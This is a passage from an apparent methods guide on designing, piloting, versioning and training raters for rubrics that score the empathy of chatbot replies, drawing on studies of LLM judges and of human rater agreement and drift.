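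Finally, the team should hold back some of the scored replies for the check set. In *Using Large Language Models to Support High Volume Application Review* (2026), the researchers gave a model scored statements from about nine applicants, then adjusted the prompt until the model's scores for those same statements matched. The matching scores therefore show little about how the model would score a new applicant. The US national school assessment separates teaching from checking for its human scorers, and NCES's *Training Packets* lists anchor papers, practice sets and qualifying sets separately.

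### Testing boundary examples

*Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests GUIDE, a method that automatically searches a pool of graded answers for boundary pairs, which are similar in meaning but have different scores. An LLM writes a reason for each score, such as why an answer deserves a 1 and not a 0 or a 2. GUIDE then tries many sets of 4 to 16 examples, keeps the set that produces the most accurate grades on a separate group of answers, and uses it to write better reasons for the next round.

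Chu and colleagues compared GUIDE with five other ways of choosing examples, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader each time. The table shows how often the grader gave exactly the right score, on a 0–2 scale, to chemistry students' answers and to teachers' answers about teaching maths.

| How the method chooses examples | Chemistry | Maths teaching |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Most similar to the new answer | 0.58 | 0.52 |
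| As varied as possible | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Uses those supplied, with no selection | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Searches for the most accurate set (BRIDGE) | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| GUIDE | 0.80 | 0.71 |

On a third dataset, of physics answers that either met a requirement or didn't, GUIDE reached 0.92 and random examples 0.75.

Nearly all the errors on the 0–2 scales were off by one point, and boundary examples ought to help with these. One-point errors fell from 31% of chemistry answers with the supplied examples to 20% with GUIDE, and from 37% to 28% of answers about maths teaching.

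However, much of the improvement seems to come from searching for a good set of examples, since BRIDGE does that without looking for boundaries. GUIDE's lead over BRIDGE in chemistry is five or six scores out of about 140. GUIDE also generated reasons that compared neighbouring scores, and BRIDGE did not. The results support using boundary pairs with reasons, but they don't show that the pairs would help much by themselves.

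### Asking why a reply doesn't deserve the next score

A rater can compare neighbouring scores without any examples. In *Beyond Score Prediction*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two LLMs score student essays on eight writing tasks. Before giving a final score, the model had to explain why the essay shouldn't get the next lower or next higher score. In a one-sided version, the model had to explain this only for the lower score. The table shows the average weighted kappa with human scores.

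| Model | Ordinary prompt | Both questions | Lower score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.430 | 0.462 | 0.471 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.446 | 0.473 | 0.506 |

The one-sided version probably did better because both models had been scoring too low, and the question made them look for an essay's strengths. A judge that scores too high would presumably need the opposite question. The gains were also uneven, and on one of the eight tasks Qwen's kappa fell from 0.565 to 0.478 when it was given both questions. When Jin and colleagues trained a smaller model on scored essays, adding the questions raised its kappa only from 0.802 to 0.805, so the method seems most useful for a judge without such training.

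For the job-seeker's rubric, the questions would be "Why isn't this a 3?" and "Why isn't this a 5?" They are easy to add for human raters too, though Jin and colleagues tested only models.

### Removing the examples or the detailed rubric

*Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (Huynh, Guerin and Callwood, 2026) studied admissions interviews for healthcare courses, a subject closer to empathy. In one question, applicants described how they would respond to a grieving friend. Llama 3.1 405B's weighted kappa with human assessors on this question was 0.215 without examples and 0.363 with three examples, one low, one medium and one high.

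Kappa depended on the mix of scores, at 0.329 with three low-scoring examples and 0.280 with three high-scoring ones. The model already tended to score too generously, and high-scoring examples reinforced this, while low-scoring ones didn't show what a good answer looked like. Sets of four did worse than the best set of three, and the model's scores moved towards the score of the last example. The low-medium-high set was the best of 24 arrangements tried on this question, so its lead is probably somewhat exaggerated. Still, every arrangement with one to three examples did better than using none.

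The researchers tested how much the examples and the rubric each contributed, using two sets of school essays that had detailed rubrics. They removed the examples in one test, and in another they kept them but replaced the rubric with generic levels such as "a reasonable command of this trait". The model was Llama 4 Maverick, and the table again shows weighted kappa.

| What the model had | Essays about patience | Essays about laughter |
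|---|---|---|
| Detailed rubric and three examples | 0.638 | 0.663 |
| Generic rubric and three examples | 0.561 | 0.543 |
| Detailed rubric, no examples | 0.508 | 0.503 |

Removing the examples did more damage than making the rubric generic. This doesn't prove that examples matter more than descriptors, because the generic rubric still described every level, though vaguely. The examples also couldn't make up for the vague descriptors. The damage from removing the examples fits Lin's experiment, since an official answer is an example of a response that deserves full marks.

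### From student work to conversations

Most of this evidence comes from graded student work, not dialogue. Students usually answer the same question, so the examples in the prompt answer it too. Chatbot users all write different messages, and an example about a fourth rejection may not help much with a reply to someone whose dog has died. A team should therefore draw examples from several kinds of conversation. None of these experiments compared human raters with and without examples, so the case for giving examples to human raters rests mostly on common practice.

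In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested examples on chatbot output, though not on emotional support. They had two LLMs rate how well chatbots followed instructions. Adding a high, a medium and a low example raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.536 to 0.585 for GPT-4o and from 0.470 to 0.578 for Llama 3.1, but neither increase was statistically significant. On essays, using three examples instead of 10 to 18 lowered the correlation by at most 0.05 and sometimes raised it. Three well-chosen examples per dimension may therefore be enough to start with.

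*Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) uses an empathy judge whose prompt contains three examples for each Lend an Ear dimension, which experts had scored 1, 3 and 5. The prompt also includes seven annotated exchanges that show common mistakes and better alternatives, followed by the conversation so far and the question to answer. The five points on the scale are labelled "not at all", "slightly", "moderately", "considerably" and "very much". These labels are so vague that the meaning of each score depends largely on the examples, and there are none for a 2 or a 4.

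The judge's weighted kappa with the experts' median score averaged 0.58 across the six dimensions, equal to the best agreement between any two of the experts. It ranged from 0.76 for unsolicited advice to 0.35 for dismissing emotions. Zhan and colleagues don't report a version of the judge without the examples, so it is unclear how much the examples helped. The examples came from the same dataset as the test conversations, and any overlap would inflate the agreement.

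The job-seeker's rubric could start the same way, with a typical response at levels 1, 3 and 5 for each dimension, and add a boundary pair wherever raters disagree most.

### What examples can teach by accident

Raters may match a reply's wording to an example instead of applying the descriptor. In five of the seven annotated exchanges from Zhan and colleagues, the better alternative tells the person how things "sound" or what they "must" feel. A judge could easily learn to reward those words. One remedy is to include a low-scoring example that uses them, such as "That must be the job market. It's tough for everyone," which gets a 1 for empathy. Another is to tell raters to base the score on the descriptor. Oregon's instructions for people who score student writing are to compare each paper with the scoring guide.

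Having more than one example per level also helps. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) points out that choosing an example is subjective and that a bad choice could weaken the method. Its prompts drew on up to two articles at each level, usually in a different combination each time.

Length can mislead raters in the same way. In all seven exchanges, the better alternative is longer than the message it replaces. In the test conversations, the human supporters' messages averaged 21 words, while the models' replies averaged between 42 and 241, depending on the method. Examples from human conversations may therefore be a poor guide to scoring chatbots. In the boundary pair for the job-seeker, the response scored 3 is deliberately longer than the one scored 4.

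Cultural style is harder to correct for. Some people would find "Four? Bloody hell" a kinder response than "That must be really disappointing", while others would find it rude. The first reply could earn a 4 on the empathy rubric because it arguably conveys a feeling about the fourth rejection. But raters who share a background may agree that it is a bad reply, and if raters from several backgrounds disagree about it, the team will discard it. Either way, the selection procedure favours conventional replies. The team can counter this by keeping a few unconventional examples and explaining their scores.

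Examples can also leak into training data. Zhan and colleagues print their seven exchanges in full, including one with a 52-year-old who has just lost a job. A chatbot trained on that text might give the job-seeker a version of the recommended reply, and an LLM judge trained on it might rate that reply highly because it appeared in the training data. The score would then partly reflect memorisation. The team should keep the check set private and replace any examples that become public.

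Examples from real users also raise privacy concerns, and those users should give permission before anyone publishes their messages. Huynh, Guerin and Callwood withheld their interview data because of confidentiality and commercial conflict. If a team withholds its examples, outsiders can't see what kind of response earned a given score. The team can instead publish a separate set of constructed examples, scored by the same raters, that it never uses for training or checking.

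## Piloting the rubric and revising it

Only the people who wrote the job-seeker's rubric have used it so far. They know what each descriptor is supposed to mean, so their agreement doesn't show that anyone else would read it the same way. In a pilot, other people score a small set of replies with the rubric, and the team looks for wording that they interpret differently.

### How many replies and raters

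Published minimums for pilots are low. Bujang, Omar and colleagues (2024) calculate that 15 subjects are enough to test a five-point scale with kappa and 22 with the ICC, and they recommend about 30 to allow for non-response. But samples this small can only show that agreement is better than zero, and the kappa figure assumes that raters use all five levels equally often. If two raters score 30 replies and the true ICC is 0.6, the margin of error is about 0.23, so the pilot could easily produce an estimate of 0.4 or 0.8.

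With three raters and 60 replies, the margin falls to about 0.13, which is good enough for a first round. Six dimensions would then take about 1,000 scores. A team that wants to publish a precise figure needs more. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) collected about five ratings for each of 200 conversations about films, for a margin of about 0.06. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) needed at least 84 evaluations from each of five physicians for its five-point instrument.

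A smaller check can still be worthwhile. For *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three psychiatrists independently sorted 20 posts into four tiers of suicide risk and never differed by more than one tier. *Beyond the Flag* presents this as evidence that clinicians who didn't write the rubric can follow it, but not as an estimate of the rubric's reliability.

### Choosing replies and collecting scores

A random sample of a current chatbot's replies might contain almost no 1s or 5s. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Curbside Chatbots* when they checked an LLM judge that recorded whether chatbots recommended or discouraged mental health treatments. They oversampled responses that the judge had put in the rarer categories and limited how many could come from any one model. For the job-seeker's rubric, the team could have an LLM judge roughly score a few hundred replies and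 then draw equal numbers from each level. Varying the sample this way tends to raise kappa, so the team shouldn't report the pilot's kappa as the agreement to expect in everyday scoring.

Each rater should score every reply alone and write down the phrase that decided the score before any discussion, since people who have heard a colleague's argument may remember it as their own reason. The two raters in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), a study of safety checks for mental health chatbots, had a comment box for explaining their decisions and noting edge cases. All their disagreements on one check came from two questions of definition, which a clinician then settled in writing.

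When those raters disagreed, the researchers used the more experienced rater's label as the reference, but they also kept the other label and recomputed their results with it. This raised the number of messages counted as crises from 18 to 26 out of 94. A team that keeps only the agreed score can't check how much its results depend on whose label was used.

### Finding the levels that raters confuse

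Suppose two raters, A and B, use the empathy scale to score 60 replies to the job-seeker's first message. The table shows how many replies received each pair of scores.

| | B: 1 | B: 2 | B: 3 | B: 4 | B: 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: 1** | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **A: 2** | 1 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **A: 3** | 0 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| **A: 4** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| **A: 5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

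The raters gave the same score to the 38 replies on the diagonal. Of the 22 disagreements, 13 are between a 2 and a 3. Both raters gave 26 replies either a 2 or a 3, but they agreed on only half of these, as often as if they had chosen between the two scores at random.

A gave the higher score in seven of the disagreements and B in six. The cause is therefore more likely to be the descriptors than one rater's severity, since a more severe rater would usually give the lower score. To check, the team reads the written reasons. Most of the 13 replies resemble "That sounds really hard." Whoever gave a 2 called it a stock phrase that would fit any bad news, while whoever gave a 3 thought that "hard" conveyed how the user felt.

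The rubric supports both readings. A 2 is for stock phrases, but the note that gave the chatbot credit for "now it's quiet at home too" lets a description count as naming a feeling. Each rater remembered the note for some replies and forgot it for others. The revision limits the note and stops the two levels from overlapping:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | Expresses sympathy, but in a stock phrase that would fit any bad news | Expresses sympathy or calls the situation hard, but names no feeling |
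| **3** | Names a feeling that the user's words support | Names a feeling that the user's words support, such as disappointment; "hard", "tough" and "rough" don't count |
| **Note** | A description counts as naming a feeling if it clearly conveys one | A description counts only if it also uses a detail from the user's messages |

"That sounds really hard" is now a 2, and the reply about the quiet at home keeps its 4.

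Raters sometimes disagree for reasons other than the rubric's wording. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), an LLM judge re-graded 40 chat-based exams using the same rubric as the original LLM grader. It matched the original grade 35% of the time and was within one grade 80% of the time. The original grader had updated its grade after every turn, while the second judge read the whole transcript at once, and this difference mattered more than the choice of model. Before rewriting a descriptor, a team should check that its raters saw the same text and followed the same steps.

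### Testing the revision

The raters then need new replies, because they may remember what the group decided about the old ones. Ideally some of the raters are new too. *Development of a clinical tool for rating the body function categories* tested a Japanese guide for rating patients' body functions. It interviewed the raters from the first test, had a panel revise the guide, and ran the second test with four people who had taken no part in the first test or the revision.

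Revising a rubric may improve agreement only slightly. In Flathers and colleagues' first calibration round, nearly all the disagreement was between one pair of categories. They revised the guideline on how to tell the two apart, and Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.574 to 0.614 on a different set of responses, though part of the rise could be because those responses were easier. Agreement can also fall before it rises. In *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025), two annotators labelled psychological defences in supportive conversations over four rounds, with kappas of 0.496, 0.426, 0.642 and 0.667. The drop in the second round came after the protocol was simplified.

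*MindTailor* (2026) shows how a second round of scoring can make a rubric revision look more effective than it is. After raters showed low agreement on emotional-support replies, the researchers added clearer descriptions and examples to the rubric. They selected the 40% of samples with the most disagreement and, in most cases, asked only the raters furthest from the median to score them again. Even if the rubric had not changed, outlying scores would tend to move towards the middle on a second attempt. The final ICC of 0.645 was also for the average of five raters, which is equivalent to only about 0.27 for one rater.

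### Unused levels and overlapping dimensions

The pilot should also record how often each rater uses each level. Lopez argues in *Rating Scales and Shared Meaning* that analysts need to discover how people use a scale's categories, which may not be as intended. If one rater never gives a 5, that rater may be stricter than the others. If nobody gives a 5 to replies that the team wrote as 5s, the descriptor for that level is probably too demanding.

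Scores on some dimensions may rise and fall together. Müller and colleagues had crowdworkers rate conversations on 18 dimensions, and scores for satisfaction, trust, intention to use the system and intention to buy were so similar that they formed a single cluster. They call this a halo effect, but as with the overlapping Perceived Empathy questions, the qualities may really go together. The pilot can test this with replies that should score high on one dimension and low on another, such as a kind reply with useless advice. If raters still give similar scores on both, the cause is a halo effect or unclear descriptors.

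Each dimension needs its own agreement figure, because a pooled figure would hide the dimensions that most need work. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three LLM judges with a human consensus on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Overall kappas were between 0.56 and 0.75, but kappas on single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. In Müller and colleagues' study, the reliability of a single rating was 0.30 for accuracy and only 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed.

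### Why percentages and F1 mislead

The same 60 pairs of scores can look mediocre or excellent, depending on the statistic:

| Statistic | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 63% |
| Agreement within one level | 100% |
| Macro F1, all five levels | 0.67 |
| F1 for "high" replies, if high means 3 or more | 0.82 |
| F1 for "high" replies, if high means 4 or more | 0.93 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.89 |

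Exact agreement ignores the size of a disagreement, while agreement within one level counts scores of 2 and 3 as full agreement. Neither measure corrects for chance agreement. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that exact agreement averaged 38.6 percentage points higher than kappa across 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the human label 85% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51.

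F1 also doesn't reflect how far apart two scores are, and if a team splits the scale into high and low, the result depends on where it splits it. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, F1 between an expert and crowdworkers on whether a reply would make someone feel accepted was 16 out of 100 on the seven-point scale, but anywhere from 45 to 95 on a two-way split. Splitting can make agreement look better on other statistics too. In *Rate My Therapist*, trained raters of counsellors' empathy had an ICC of 0.60 on a seven-point scale and a kappa of 0.74 once the researchers had reduced the scores to high and low.

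Weighted kappa is the best single figure in the table, but it was 0.89 even though the raters couldn't tell a 2 from a 3. It should appear alongside the table of levels they confused.

### Setting a target

A sensible target for pilot raters is the agreement that trained experts reach on the same dimension. In the comparison of empathy frameworks, experts' median kappa was 0.39 for validating emotions and 0.77 for practical advice, so a kappa of 0.50 would be good for the first and poor for the second. Because kappa depends on the spread of scores, it is best to have a few experts score the same pilot replies.

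Matching experts' ratings isn't enough if the experts hardly agree with each other. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI replies about mental health. Their single-rater ICC was below 0.40 on every factor and only 0.087 for boundaries and ethical disclaimers. The study attributes this low agreement to principled differences between clinical frameworks. Rewording the rubric won't resolve such differences, so the team has to either choose one view and state it in the rubric or report the views separately.

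### When raters agree on the wrong thing

An easy way to raise agreement is to tell raters what to do when they are unsure. In the pilot for *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), annotators fell short of a preset kappa of 0.7 when judging whether a chatbot had changed its position for a principled reason or given in. The revised rubric required a quotation to support "principled", added a category for borderline cases, and made "capitulation" the default for ambiguous ones. Kappa rose to 0.74 for one chatbot and 0.72 for the other. But the default also raises the measured rate of capitulation, because it counts ambiguous cases as capitulation.

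In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether clarifying a rubric brings LLM judges' scores closer to human judgment. They set their hypotheses, measures and success criteria before the evaluation began. Five LLM judges from three companies scored material that people had already rated: news summaries from SummEval, replies to medical questions from HealthBench, and replies from USR, a set of conversations about factual topics.

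The rubrics contained 75 separate clauses. On a fifth of the material, the judges marked each clause as pass, fail or not applicable and gave their reasons. Han and Kim picked out 23 clauses on which pairs of judges disagreed most often within each rubric. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrote these clauses using the judges' reasons and the items that had divided them, and added examples where the judges had been unanimous about some. It never saw the human ratings. As a control, the same model rewrote 23 clauses chosen at random from the rest. (Han and Kim also planned to hand some clauses over to simple programs, but the editor found none that were suitable.)

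The judges then scored the remaining material. The table shows the differences in agreement.

| Dataset | Judges with each other, compared with the original rubric | Judges with each other, compared with the control | Judges with people, compared with the original rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| USR | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

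The first two columns use Krippendorff's alpha. The last uses rank correlation for SummEval and USR and F1 for HealthBench.

Only the two increases on SummEval met both criteria for an effect: a rise of at least 0.05 and a confidence interval that excluded zero. Rewriting the contested clauses raised alpha from 0.577 to 0.646, while rewriting random clauses barely changed it, so targeting the contested clauses helped. The judges came no closer to the experts, though. The 95% interval for that change runs from −0.037 to 0.021, which is consistent with a small gain but not a large one.

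HealthBench and USR showed no clear change of either kind. HealthBench was a weak test of the method because the rewritten clauses applied to only 15% of its items. Its drop in agreement with physicians wasn't significant after correction for the nine comparisons. On all three datasets, the judges agreed slightly better with people when the editor had rewritten the random clauses than when it had rewritten the contested ones, but the intervals for these differences all included zero, so this is suggestive at most.

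Han and Kim's explanation is that disagreement shows that a clause has two readings, but not which one the human raters had in mind. If the editor picks the other reading, the judges will agree on the wrong one. The study was limited because three of the five judges came from the same model family as the editor, each clause got only one rewrite, and the human ratings were noisy. But the explanation applies equally to people. The job-seeker's team could have ruled that "That sounds really hard" deserves a 3, and its raters would probably have agreed just as well. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, and human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

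### Checking validity in a pilot

The easiest check is to have judges score replies whose quality is already known. Before their main test, Han and Kim had every judge score 30 short items they had written to be clearly good or clearly bad. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the reply asks the user no follow-up questions, but two judges passed a reply that consisted entirely of such questions. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, correctly explained that the reply failed and then marked the criterion as met. Judges could make a similar mistake with the job-seeker's rubric, because a 5 for unsolicited advice is bad.

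Obvious cases catch only obvious failures, so the pilot should also include replies that sound better or worse than they are:

- "I'm so, so sorry! But honestly, everyone gets rejected, and you'll laugh about this one day."
- "Fourth no this year, and nobody asking about it at home. Discouraging."

If raters give the first reply the higher empathy score, they are rewarding warmth instead of following the descriptors.

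A second check is to ask the people who received the replies. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, crowdworkers came closer than experts to the recipients' ratings on six of the Perceived Empathy questions, with a median kappa of 0.33 versus 0.11 for experts. The paper points out that crowdworkers and recipients may both simply have been generous. Still, a rubric that experts apply consistently could measure skilled technique more than whether recipients felt understood. A team can ask pilot users "Did this reply show an understanding of your situation?" and check whether replies with higher rubric scores get more positive answers.

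Later outcomes are harder to use. The team could ask the job-seeker a week later whether they phoned the employer and whether it helped, but the answer would depend heavily on the employer. Averaging out such influences takes many conversations, and Bujang and colleagues advise leaving validity to the full study because of sample size. The pilot can at least test whether users answer the follow-up question.

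### Criteria that change during grading

People often work out what they want while they are grading. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) describes this in a study of nine people who build software with LLMs. They graded GPT-3.5 Turbo's attempts to pick out well-known names from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, and also reinterpreted their existing criteria. For example, two first failed any output containing something other than a proper noun, but later decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. One of these two gave bad grades to outputs they thought were fine, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. The paper calls these changes criteria drift and suggests that criteria may never fully settle, though its sessions lasted only about an hour.

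Some of these changes improve a rubric, and others lower the standard to whatever the model produces. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also reports that participants revised their criteria after reading outputs, but it doesn't settle whether those revisions improved the criteria or lowered the standard. A practical test is whether the change would still make sense for a different chatbot. Accepting "That sounds really hard" as a 3 because the chatbot uses it constantly would fail this test.

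Raters may score the same item differently on a second occasion, even when the criteria are fixed. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice on the same scales, typically about three weeks apart. The ICC between the two overall ratings was 0.586. The average rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which was not statistically significant, and the researchers weighted each quality about the same both times. Most of the change looks like noise in individual scores rather than a shared shift in standards. Even so, it affected the evaluation of an AI system tuned to the first ratings. The system appeared to choose better ideas the second time, but the gain disappeared after a correction for the change in ratings of the repeated idea.

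### Freezing the rubric and numbering its versions

The team should freeze the rubric when a round of scoring new replies leads to no changes and the remaining disagreements are spread across the table instead of concentrated at one boundary. Raters then use the frozen version to score everything that will count towards the results, including any pilot replies the team wants to keep.

Flathers and colleagues froze their lists of treatments as version 1.0.0 before collecting data and recorded a checksum, a short code that is computed from the files and changes if anyone edits them. When chatbots named treatments that weren't on the lists, the researchers saved those treatments for the next version. Han and Kim published a dated log of every change to their plan and the reason for it. The MITI manual by Moyers and colleagues opens with a list of revisions. One, in version 4.2, is an instruction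 to coders not to penalise clinicians whose clients never talk about changing.

A version number is most useful if it also indicates whether old and new scores are comparable. The job-seeker's rubric might have this history:

| Version | Change | Are older scores still comparable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0.0 | Rubric frozen after the pilot | – |
| 1.0.1 | Spelling corrected | Yes |
| 1.1.0 | Boundary pair added for 3 and 4 | Probably, but check |
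| 2.0.0 | Empathy scale split into two dimensions | No |

To check version 1.1.0, raters score the same replies with the old and new versions of the rubric, without knowing their earlier scores. If the average scores or the pattern of which levels raters confuse changes noticeably, the team should renumber the new version as 2.0.0 and re-score any older replies it wants to compare with new ones.

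## Training human raters and detecting drift

Raters can change how they apply a rubric even when its wording is frozen. Suppose Carla scores a few hundred chatbot replies a week for the job-seeker's team. If she gives "I'm so sorry to hear that" a 2 for empathy in January and a 3 in March, the chatbot's average empathy score will rise even if its replies stay the same.

### Why raters drift

Fatigue is an obvious cause of drift. To tell a 3 from a 4 on the empathy scale, Carla has to check the reply against the user's message. Late in a long session, she may judge the reply by its general tone instead, or give a 3 whenever she is unsure. This would probably show up more as halo or crowding than as a change in her average score.

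Another cause is contrast with whatever the rater has just read. In *Integrating behavioral assessment in instructional design for competency-based medical education*, Williams, Lazzara and colleagues (2024) list this among the well-known biases in observational ratings. After five replies like "There are plenty of other jobs out there," a stock phrase of sympathy can look better than it is. These effects partly cancel out if the replies come in random order, but not if Carla scores all the old chatbot's replies before she starts on the new one's.

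A rising general standard causes drift more slowly. As chatbots improve, Carla sees fewer bad replies, and a reply that once impressed her starts to look ordinary. She scores more severely, so a chatbot that has improved may get the same scores as before.

Raters can also become more lenient when their scores start to have consequences. The National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991), a review of research on rating employees, reports that ratings are usually higher when they affect decisions such as pay than when they are used only for research. Carla might also score more generously if she learned that a low average would delay a colleague's release.

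Private rules are the hardest cause of drift to spot. If Carla and Ben decide between themselves that "rough" counts as naming a feeling after all, they will go on agreeing, so the kappa between them won't show the change. Williams and colleagues recommend sending every revision of the scoring guide to all raters with the changes marked, which at least lets everyone see such decisions.

Studies disagree about how much raters drift. Zupanc and Štrumbelj (2018), in *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability*, review earlier studies of scoring essays and similar tasks. Most of these studies covered only three to seven days. Several found changes in severity, and one found none. In one study, scores differed between days by 0.14 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

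Zupanc and Štrumbelj analysed 38,910 school-leaving essays that 221 Slovenian teachers had scored over five years. Teachers who were severe in one year tended to be severe in the others, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.55. Neither their severity relative to one another nor their consistency drifted noticeably as they gained years of scoring. But the study could not have detected all the teachers becoming more lenient together, because the model sets their average severity to zero and the essay topic changed every year.

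### How anchors should help

When a scale has only numbers, the easiest way to score a reply is to compare it with others the rater remembers, and those change from week to week. A level descriptor gives the rater a fixed comparison. For example, "I'm so sorry to hear that" names no feeling, so it scores a 2 whether the previous five replies were cruel or brilliant.

Anchored descriptors should work best against contrast effects and rising standards. They protect less against fatigue, since a tired rater may stop consulting them, and offer almost no protection against a rater's private rules, because those rules are about how to read the descriptors.

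The best test of whether anchors keep scores steady would have two groups of people score the same replies for several months, one with anchors and one without. Research on rating formats has mostly measured errors and agreement on a single occasion, so it can show whether anchors make scores more accurate but gives only weak evidence about drift.

### Anchored and unanchored scales

Most of this research is about rating people's work. *An empirical comparison of the relative effects of rater response biases* (1974) tried to separate the effect of a rating form's anchors from the effect of its dimensions. Thirty graduate students rated three professors who had taught them. One form had behavioural anchors on dimensions developed by Smith and Kendall's method, in which people sort examples of behaviour. A second had the same dimensions without the anchors, and a third had dimensions the researchers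 had chosen in advance.

Ratings on all three forms showed leniency and a type of halo effect. Some evidence indicated that the developed dimensions reduced leniency and made the ratings reflect real differences between the professors more closely. This suggests that defining the dimensions helped more than the anchors did, but the evidence is slight because there were only three professors.

According to the National Research Council, several later reviews also agree that the type of scale has very little effect on rating quality, as long as the dimensions and anchors are clearly defined. The Council also found no compelling evidence that behaviourally based scales work better than other scales developed with the same care.

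The reviews' conclusion applies to scales with clear anchors, so it doesn't show that a team can do without them. The Council also warns that some studies used the method for developing anchored scales to choose the dimensions for every scale they compared. The other scales therefore benefited from that method too, and those studies tested little more than differences in how the form looked.

Individual studies have had mixed results. In *Revisiting Rating Format Research* (1999), 90 people read descriptions of hypothetical teachers and rated them on a computer. Scales without anchors produced more accurate ratings than behaviourally anchored ones on some measures, and more agreement between raters. Blair, Meriac and colleagues tested a new way of presenting the items on a rating form, which they call frame-of-reference scales. In a field study, these scales reduced error and the overlap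 between dimensions compared with traditional scales.

The National Research Council cites some evidence that anchors can also lead raters to look only for the behaviours on the scale and miss others that matter. A rater checking that a reply mentions a feeling and a detail might give a 4 to "Oh, a fourth rejection, how disappointing for you" and miss the sarcasm.

These findings may not transfer well to rating chatbots. Managers usually rate months of work from memory. Some of the research the Council reviews suggests that they remember a general impression, such as "responsible", and reconstruct the person's behaviour from it when they fill in the form, when an anchor can't help much. Carla can check the reply on her screen against the descriptor, so anchors are more likely to help her, although none of these studies tested that.

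To write anchors, the job-seeker's team has to work out what separates a good reply from a bad one, and much of the benefit probably comes from doing that. Giving raters the finished descriptors doesn't ensure that they will all apply them the same way.

### Frame-of-reference training

In frame-of-reference training, raters practise on cases that experts have already scored, then discuss any differences until they share a standard. For the job-seeker's rubric, a trainer would explain the descriptors and have trainees score several replies alone. The trainer would then reveal the agreed scores and the feature that decided each one. One trainee's empathy scores might look like this:

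| Reply | Trainee | Agreed | Deciding feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That sounds so tough. I'm really here for you, whatever you need." | 3 | 2 | "Tough" doesn't name a feeling |
| "Discouraging, four times in one year." | 2 | 4 | Names a feeling and ties it to the four rejections |
| "A fourth rejection must be so disappointing. Your partner is obviously avoiding the subject." | 5 | 4 | States the guess about the partner as fact |

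The trainee seems to be rewarding warmth and length. The next batch should therefore include more short, plain replies that deserve a 4.

*Rater training for performance appraisal*, a 1994 meta-analysis, covers this method and three others. Error training warns raters about halo, leniency and similar errors. Performance dimension training explains what each dimension means, and behavioural observation training teaches raters to notice and record behaviour.

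Warning raters about errors doesn't seem to make their scores more accurate. Pulakos's 1984 dissertation, *The Interactive Effects of Format and Training on Performance Appraisal Accuracy*, cites five studies in which error training had virtually no effect on accuracy. One likely reason is that a rater trying to avoid halo may give different scores to two dimensions that deserve the same one.

The evidence for frame-of-reference training is better. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, included more than four times as many studies as the 1994 meta-analysis and found that the training improves accuracy. It appeared to most improve behavioural accuracy, which is how well raters register what the person did, and psychologist Walter Borman's differential accuracy, which is based on the correlation between a rater's scores and the expert scores on each dimension.

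A correlation doesn't reflect severity, so a trainee who scores every reply one point too high can still do very well on Borman's measure. A team should also compare each trainee's average with the average of the agreed scores.

The training needs to suit the scale. Pulakos had 144 people rate videotaped performances, some with anchored scales and some with behavioural observation scales, on which raters record how often a behaviour occurs. In each group, some people were trained for anchored scales, some for observation scales, and the rest not at all. Training for anchored scales helped most with anchored scales, and only training for observation scales helped with observation scales. Matched training also increased agreement between raters. Neither format was consistently more accurate. A lack of suitable training may partly explain why comparisons of formats have been so inconclusive,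 since a study can't show much about anchors if its raters never learned to use them.

Rater training doesn't always help. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity of surgical skill assessments*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they assessed trainees' suturing and knot-tying. The training had no significant effect. A trial of this size could miss a moderate benefit, and surgeons may already agree on what a good knot looks like. Empathy ratings have more room for improvement, since even communication experts agreed only modestly on whether a reply validated someone's emotions.

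Practice seems to be an important part of the method. *Rater training*, an experiment that tested parts of frame-of-reference training separately, found that repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, even compared with a demanding control group. Williams and colleagues repeat their cycle of training and discussion until raters reach acceptable agreement on every item. They used it to train people who normally play patients in medical training, and this group could then score over 200 recorded patient handovers in about two weeks.

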